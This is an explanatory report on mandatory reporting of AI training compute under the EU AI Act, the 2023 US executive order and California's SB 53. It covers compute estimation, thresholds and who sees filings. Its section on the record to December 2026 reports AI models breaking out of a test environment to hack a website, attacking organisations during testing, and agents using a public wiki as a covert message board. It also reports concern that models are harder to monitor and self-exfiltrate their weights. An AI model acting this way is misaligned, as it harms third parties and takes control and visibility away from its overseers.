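# Mandatory reporting of AI training compute: what regulators and rivals learn from it

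## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Companies that build large models track it closely because computing time is one of their largest costs. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have also used it to decide which companies must report on their work to the government or the public. Each law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A company that trains models above the threshold, called a frontier developer, may have to notify an authority, test its models or publish a safety plan.

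A regulator can use a compute figure to pick out the few models that deserve close examination. A competing company or a foreign government can use the same figure to judge how much a rival has invested and how much catching up would cost. Whether mandatory reports mainly help oversight or mainly give competitors a target to beat depends on who sees the figure and how much they can learn from it.

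### A total, not a speed

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The two most important thresholds in current law are 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, for the number of operations a chip can perform in one second. The two differ as distance differs from speed. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Even a specialist summary of the EU rules, the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), mistakenly defines training compute as a number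 of operations "per second". By that definition, reaching the EU threshold would take a machine with about ten billion of NVIDIA's later H100 chips. The two are easy to confuse because the US executive order of 2023 used both, a total for models and a speed for large computing clusters.

### Two ways to count

Developers estimate the total number of operations from either the model's design or the hardware used to train it.

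The first method starts from two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

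C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, traces the approximation to a 2020 paper from OpenAI. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both inputs for a recent model in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for any one token, in this case 49 billion parameters. Those active parameters are the ones to count. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so

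C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

a little under the EU threshold. Anyone who put in all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get 3.2 × 10^26, which is above the American thresholds as well.

The formula leaves out some computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the texts a model reads, but for most models the omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked the formula against a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25.

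The second method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that large runs typically achieve 30–50%. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take 29 days. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's site in Memphis became the first cluster of that size in July 2024. A cluster of 2,048 chips of the same speed, the number DeepSeek used for its earlier V3 model, would take almost four years.

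Each method can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues report that the two usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The researchers suggest that regulators ask for both. A developer with full records can make a more accurate estimate, and the European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

It is harder to decide where training begins and ends. After the main phase, called pre-training, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions or reasons at length. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later rounds usually added only about 1% to the total. The EU counts all computing that adds to the model's capabilities. Under its guidelines, a developer that generates 100 artificial training examples for its own use and keeps the best ten must count the computing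 used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

The 1% figure is out of date. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on the later rounds of training. The choice of rule could determine DeepSeek-V4-Pro's legal status, since further training that used just over 3% as much compute as pre-training would bring the total above 10^25.

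### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators worry about the harm a model might do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has already reserved the chips and fixed the size of the model and its data. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will cross a threshold. An authority told at that point can prepare its own tests, and the developer can tighten security before there is a finished model to steal.

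Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold excludes small companies and universities without a separate test of size. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. They called their rental price optimistic, and they left out staff and experiments. A supporter of California's law, quoted in the state legislature's analysis of the bill, described the companies above 10^26 as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

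Compute is also easier to agree on than danger. Two honest engineers with the same records will calculate roughly the same total, even if they might disagree about whether the model is "dangerous". A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure from its own usage records without seeing the model. A developer can evade the rule by using less compute, but with the same methods it will end up with a weaker model, whereas it could train a model to do badly on a particular test and lose little.

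Reporting compute matters only if compute is related to what models can do. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, though less regularly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how stable the link is. They gathered scores on six tests for about 7,000 versions of models and estimated, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% exceed. They then fitted this ceiling to older models and checked it against newer ones. The ceiling hardly moved on four of the six tests, but in mathematics it kept rising, so the top models at a given level of compute scored higher each year.

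That is decent support for using compute as a rough filter, but much weaker support for treating it as a measure of danger, because compute is only loosely linked to capability, and capability is even more loosely linked to harm. Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for compute thresholds, accept this limit. They would use compute only to pick which models get a closer look, and would base safety measures on tests of the models themselves. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

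A fixed threshold catches more models over time because training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. It estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend at the time of that estimate continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

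### What the report contains and who reads it

A compute report differs from a capability report, though arguments about "reporting" often confuse the two. A compute report gives the number of operations used to train a model, perhaps with the method behind the estimate. A capability report describes what the model can do, usually with test results and a risk assessment. It might cover whether the model can break into a protected computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. A large compute figure does not establish that a model can do any of these things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute and capability thresholds as tools with separate functions, neither of which can replace the other. In practice, lawmakers use compute figures to decide who must produce capability reports.

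Either document can go only to an authority or to the public. A confidential filing goes to an authority that must keep it from the public. The European Commission, for example, undertakes to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtains while supervising AI developers. Public disclosure is information that anyone can read, including a competitor or a foreign state. DeepSeek's report on V4 is a voluntary public disclosure. It gives the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which a rival can multiply to estimate the training compute. A law can also combine the two approaches. California's requires companies to publish safety documents but lets them black out trade secrets.

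The public has no such numbers for many models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. When developers disclosed too little, its researchers often estimated compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with an accurate filing therefore knows a figure that rivals can only estimate. Much of the worry about racing concerns figures that rivals can see. Anyone who extends that worry to confidential filings has to explain how rivals would learn the figures, whether through a leak, an official's remark or a published summary.

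### Three laws and their thresholds

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The duties for developers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. The threshold is not among the eleven changes that *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law of July 2026, lists.
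- September 2025: California's SB 53 becomes law on the 29th and takes effect in January 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives its threshold as 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning.

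## What does the EU AI Act make developers report, and who can read it?

The EU AI Act requires developers to report training compute in two ways. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission of the total. Most developers of general-purpose models, including models much smaller than that, must also record the figure in technical documentation that authorities can ask to see. Both the notification and the documentation are confidential, and the Act does not require anyone to publish a developer's total.

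The rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Only the Commission enforces them, through its AI Office.

### From the threshold to the safety duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is outside the rules however much compute it used. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest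 models among its examples were university and non-profit research models, which the Act was not meant to cover.

Article 51 creates a higher class, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the class, using criteria such as how many parameters and users it has. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were doing so.

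Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification gives the total training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the company.

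Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, a description of the training data, the computing resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the compute, so anyone who obtained that figure could often work backwards to the compute. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

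Article 55 adds duties that amount to capability reporting, but only for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), developers must test the model before first putting it on the market, but they may use their own staff. Serious incidents include deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

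### What a developer must count, and when

Under the guidelines, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts, with some exceptions that could matter near the threshold. A developer may leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data that anyone can download, and the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. If a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then 5 × 10^24 to train a small one that imitates it, the small model's total is 5 × 10^24 plus any compute used to generate private training examples. The small model may therefore stay below the threshold while having much of the larger model's ability. The Commission would then have to use its power of designation to bring it under the rules for models above the threshold.

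Developers may use either counting method but must write down their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Training with less precise numbers can save developers time and money, but they cannot count those operations for less.

The permitted error of 30% makes the second significant figure less informative than it looks. A notified total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin also makes it harder to tell whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding 30% gives 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin exists mainly because developers have to estimate early, before they know exactly how training will go.

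Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, because the European Commission wants to know about planned runs. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins then, even though no model exists yet. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its compute use, including after release, because any further training it does counts towards the same model's total. The Commission may therefore learn that a company is starting a very large run well before the public hears of the model, and that timing could be more useful to a rival than the compute figure.

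When it notifies, a developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. It has to show that the model, despite its compute, is less capable than the most advanced models. The Article 55 duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on safety measures, so a model that could help someone build a weapon stays in the systemic-risk class even if the developer has trained it to refuse. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft of its decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

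This procedure partly makes up for using a fixed threshold while training compute keeps growing. What counts as "most advanced" changes over time, and the guidelines allow the Commission to consider how far a model exceeds 10^25. A developer just above that threshold in late 2026, when the leading companies train with far more compute, has a plausible case. But the Commission asks developers who contest the presumption for actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises them to add the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. To avoid the safety duties, a company may have to disclose details that it considers more valuable than the compute total.

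### Who gets which document

| What the developer produces | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification above 10^25 FLOP, with the total | Yes | Not automatically | No | No |
| Technical documentation, with compute and energy | On request | On request | No | No |
| Integration documentation, with number of parameters | On request | On request | Yes | No |
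| Serious incident reports | Yes | Where appropriate | No | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, provides a form for the required documentation. Boxes beside each entry show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model. The compute and energy entries are only for the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office must say why it is requesting information and ask only for the entries it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a product, such as a recruitment tool, that runs on another company's model.

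Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, which checks their compliance and keeps copies of the documentation, according to a table of duties by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A private firm in Europe may therefore also hold an American company's compute total, though the company chooses that firm.

Downstream companies receive enough information to build on the model safely. Annex XII requires developers to give them the architecture and the number of parameters, but not the amount of training data or compute, and developers may still protect their trade secrets. Under the guidelines, a company that substantially modifies a model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Because the company may be unable to know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines provide a fallback of a third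 of the legal threshold.

Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training, mainly to help copyright holders. On the Commission's template, they give the amount of text only in wide bands, the highest of which is more than ten trillion tokens. Even a rival that knew the number of parameters could learn very little about training compute from this. For a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters on every token, the top band implies at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, with no upper limit.

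A public list of systemic-risk models would come closer to revealing compute. Article 52, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish this list and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first list and does not require it to include compute totals. A model's presence on the list would suggest that its developer had used more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more. Even that would be uncertain, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Rivals would learn almost nothing from the listing of a leading company's well-known model, but they would learn more if the company's ability to train at that scale had been in doubt.

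Article 78 covers everything that authorities collect under the Act. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

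### The objection to filing with a foreign authority

Most of the leading developers are American, so in practice the Act makes American companies file commercially sensitive figures with a foreign authority. When Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced in July 2025 that the company would sign the Code of Practice, he warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and offering models in Europe. The objection is also political, because the Commission promotes European AI companies as well as supervising their American competitors. An American official might reasonably ask why the Commission should know when an American company is about to start its largest training run.

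The Commission says in its guidelines that the duties apply to developers that sell in the EU, whether they are European or foreign. It promises to keep the information it obtains confidential under Article 78, and it encourages developers to talk informally with the AI Office during training so that problems don't delay a release.

Confidentiality is a good answer to the fear that competitors will read the filings, but a weaker answer to the complaint about the Commission itself, which still sees them. How much this matters depends on the document. A compute total with a 30% margin of error, for a model the company intends to sell in Europe anyway, reveals little about how to build the model. The full technical documentation, or a filing that contests the presumption, could reveal much more.

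### The record up to December 2026

The notification duty began on 2 August 2025. Developers already training or planning a systemic-risk model for the EU market were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers of models already on sale had until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act. The Act does not require the Commission to announce notifications, so the public record contains much more information about incidents and enforcement than about compute.

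The Commission's list of the Code's signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out the transparency chapter, which contains the documentation form. Companies that don't sign all of the Code must show the AI Office by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

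For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models even before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving a false or incomplete answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), which is the main legal pressure on a developer to report its compute honestly. The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

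The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Training compute was not among the topics she mentioned. She said some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

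Security incidents had made these questions urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

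In September the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about a separate episode, in which OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Its spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report "without undue delay". He said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

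The Commission formally questioned the two companies in October and later asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

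Any investigation will have to deal with a gap in the Act, which exempts research and applies most of its duties to models on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that when the inquiry became public, it was already unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question also matters for compute reporting, because if the duties reach only models that a company means to sell in the EU, a developer could train a very large model for internal use and never have to notify the Commission.

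The threshold and timetable for these duties have not changed. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. The Act lets the European Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

Checking the figures is a separate problem for the AI Office. In November 2026 several civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about compute use, Uuk reports. The Commission can already demand a developer's records and test its model, but testing does not show how much compute the developer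 used to train it. The Act also does not require the cloud companies that rent out the chips to report large training runs.

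## What did the 2023 US executive order collect, and for what purpose?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nearly two years before the EU's notification duty began. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from US companies that were developing the most powerful AI models or owned the largest computing clusters. The government wanted to know what companies planned to train, how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. It wanted this information partly to guard against dangerous models and partly to make sure that the American defence industry could use good ones.

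### What the order asked for

The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many subjects and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the models policymakers had in mind. Officials cannot tell from outside whether a model fits this definition, so section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set numerical thresholds to apply until the Secretary defined others.

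| What triggers a report | Threshold | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, ownership and security of the model weights, safety test results |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power |

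The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, a training run at the biological threshold would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The cluster threshold is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

Training compute determined who had to report, but the order did not list a model's compute total among the things to be reported, whereas the EU asks for the total to two significant figures. Most of the information the order required was about the model's capabilities or security. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model weights, the parameter values someone would need to copy to steal the model. They also had to report the results of "red-team" (adversarial) tests. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on such tests, companies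 had to report the results of any they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The same section also sought information on foreign developers. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold. The report would include the customer's identity. The stated reason was the risk of cyberattacks, and the legal basis was a separate law on economic emergencies.

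### A Korean War law and its promise of secrecy

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from American companies. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to help the president secure supplies for the military, and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include energy, critical infrastructure, homeland security and space. Section 705 lets the president demand any information he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Presidents have delegated that power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it. BIS also runs American export controls.

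The government had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. The order used section 705 to require ongoing reporting.

Section 705 also prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing what it collects, unless the president determines that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defence. The statute therefore protected a company's answers from its competitors, but much less from other parts of the government. BIS normally carries out these surveys at the request of offices in the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies.

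### One survey and a plan for quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

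Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months of the notice's due date. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer if BIS asked. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

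BIS had to ask about the subjects in the order, but it could also ask about anything else related to a model's safety or reliability, or to national security. Those questions could cover the compute total, the model's design or the training data. BIS did not propose a limit like the EU's, which allows the AI Office to request only what it strictly needs.

The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so that a company couldn't halve its total by counting them as one. It counted fine-tuning as training. BIS raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models for a separate survey.

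The six-month horizon matters more for the question of racing than any of these details. A developer in Europe must notify the Commission of one model at a time, after estimating that it will cross the threshold. BIS would instead have held a rolling list of the largest training runs that every American company planned, including runs for models that might never be sold.

### The regulator as customer and competitor

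Much of BIS's explanation of why the government wanted this list concerns supply. Officials needed to know how many American companies were building such models, or had the hardware to build them, to decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". BIS also wrote that American defence manufacturers would need to incorporate AI to remain competitive, because other countries were building it into their armed forces.

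Even the safety questions had a military purpose. Test results would help the government judge whether a model was reliable enough for equipment whose failure could kill people. Security details would help it identify models that a hostile state might disable or manipulate. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so it could prepare for adversaries or terrorists using them and make sure safeguards against theft and misuse were in place. This last purpose is closest to what people usually mean by AI safety.

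BIS had a legal reason to write this way, because an agency relying on the Defense Production Act has to connect its questions to national defence. Bullock observes that a significant part of the notice does so. The wording is therefore weak evidence of what officials cared about most. But the stated purpose was more than a formality, since the Act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of the country's ability to defend itself.

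American developers had less reason to fear reporting to BIS than to the European Commission, which promotes their European competitors. BIS sells no models, and section 705 barred it from giving one company's plans to another. The proposed reporting duty also did not cover foreign companies developing models abroad, so most reports would have come from companies that the US government wanted to succeed.

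The US government, however, is itself a competitor in the competition between states. Suppose the filings had shown that no American company planned a run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. An official concerned only with safety would have had little to do, but one responsible for keeping ahead of China might have seen a reason to subsidise a larger run. The filings could therefore have encouraged racing even if they had stayed confidential.

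The filings would have been a poor basis for such a decision on their own, because they covered only the American side of the race. The cloud reports would have added some foreign training runs, but only those on American companies' machines. The government also had public evidence of the industry's scale, such as Epoch AI's tracking of large models, which BIS cited in its notice. The filings would have added advance warning and detail, which are useful to both a safety regulator and a competitor. The distinction between regulator and rival is therefore sound for competing companies but much weaker for governments.

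### The objections in 2023 and 2024

Critics of the order argued that the president was using wartime powers to control private industry in peacetime. Several prominent Republicans said this after Biden signed the order, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, repeated it in its comment on the BIS proposal. The foundation called the Defense Production Act an emergency statute that the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes unconnected with defence production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, warning that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on Americans' businesses.

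Bullock considers this a reasonable policy objection but thinks it fails as a legal one. Section 705 is broad, and nothing in it prevents a survey from continuing indefinitely. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for matters far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company required to report, and none of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

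Those companies did worry about their secrets. Anthropic asked BIS to handle the answers securely, collect them twice a year instead of quarterly, and allow more time for replies. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from the order. A limit on use would address a company's fear that the government might use its plans for industrial policy, but this wording is loose enough to allow that, because ensuring "availability" could include subsidising a new model. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and invited advice on how to collect and store it.

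Supporters of the rule valued its legal force. Developers had already promised to share safety information voluntarily, but they could decide what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS could set the questions, and companies that refused to answer could face civil or criminal penalties. Bullock also expected the work to teach officials which information was worth asking for, which the government would need to know before it could regulate these models in any other way.

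The concern about burdening small companies was easier to dismiss, at least for general-purpose models. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total work for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. A company in the field officially counted as small if its annual revenue was no more than $47 million, which is less than the estimated $70 million cost of a single training run at the threshold. A small company or a university could still cross the lower threshold for biological models, a problem BIS postponed along with the separate survey.

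### Revocation before the first model crossed the threshold

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, which he said hindered innovation. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, but it removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. In October 2024, Bullock had thought BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. The companies' willingness to comply had made a lawsuit unlikely, but the reporting requirement still depended on an executive order that a new president could revoke.

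The order was in force for less than fifteen months. The government ended the reporting requirement a month before the release of Grok-3, which, as far as outsiders can tell, was the first model large enough to trigger it. The threshold for computing clusters mattered sooner, because xAI's Memphis site was already about that size in July 2024.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the January 2024 survey changed any decision. BIS's notice, published more than seven months later, does not describe the answers or connect them with a policy. It cites Epoch AI's public research for its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", although BIS had the companies' own answers by then. BIS may have relied on public research because section 705 would have kept it from publishing the replies. This secrecy protects companies' plans from competitors, but it also makes it hard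 for the public to judge whether collecting them was worthwhile.

### The federal review of 2026

The federal government returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing such models, but he held off, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Newsday. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

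The new order selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks, decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the government's access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections. The review goes further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself instead of relying on a company's account of it. But the order does not require developers to tell the government in advance about a large training run.

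The government now mixes oversight and competition more openly than it did in 2024. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore helps decide which models need a security review and is also among the agencies that stand to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the further problem that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give spies and hackers an attractive target. A foreign rival could obtain a confidential filing this way.

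Whether the review is truly voluntary is disputed. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise licensing or advance permission for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This removed the models from public access altogether, although the Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now need permission in practice. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view that refusing would be risky for a developer.

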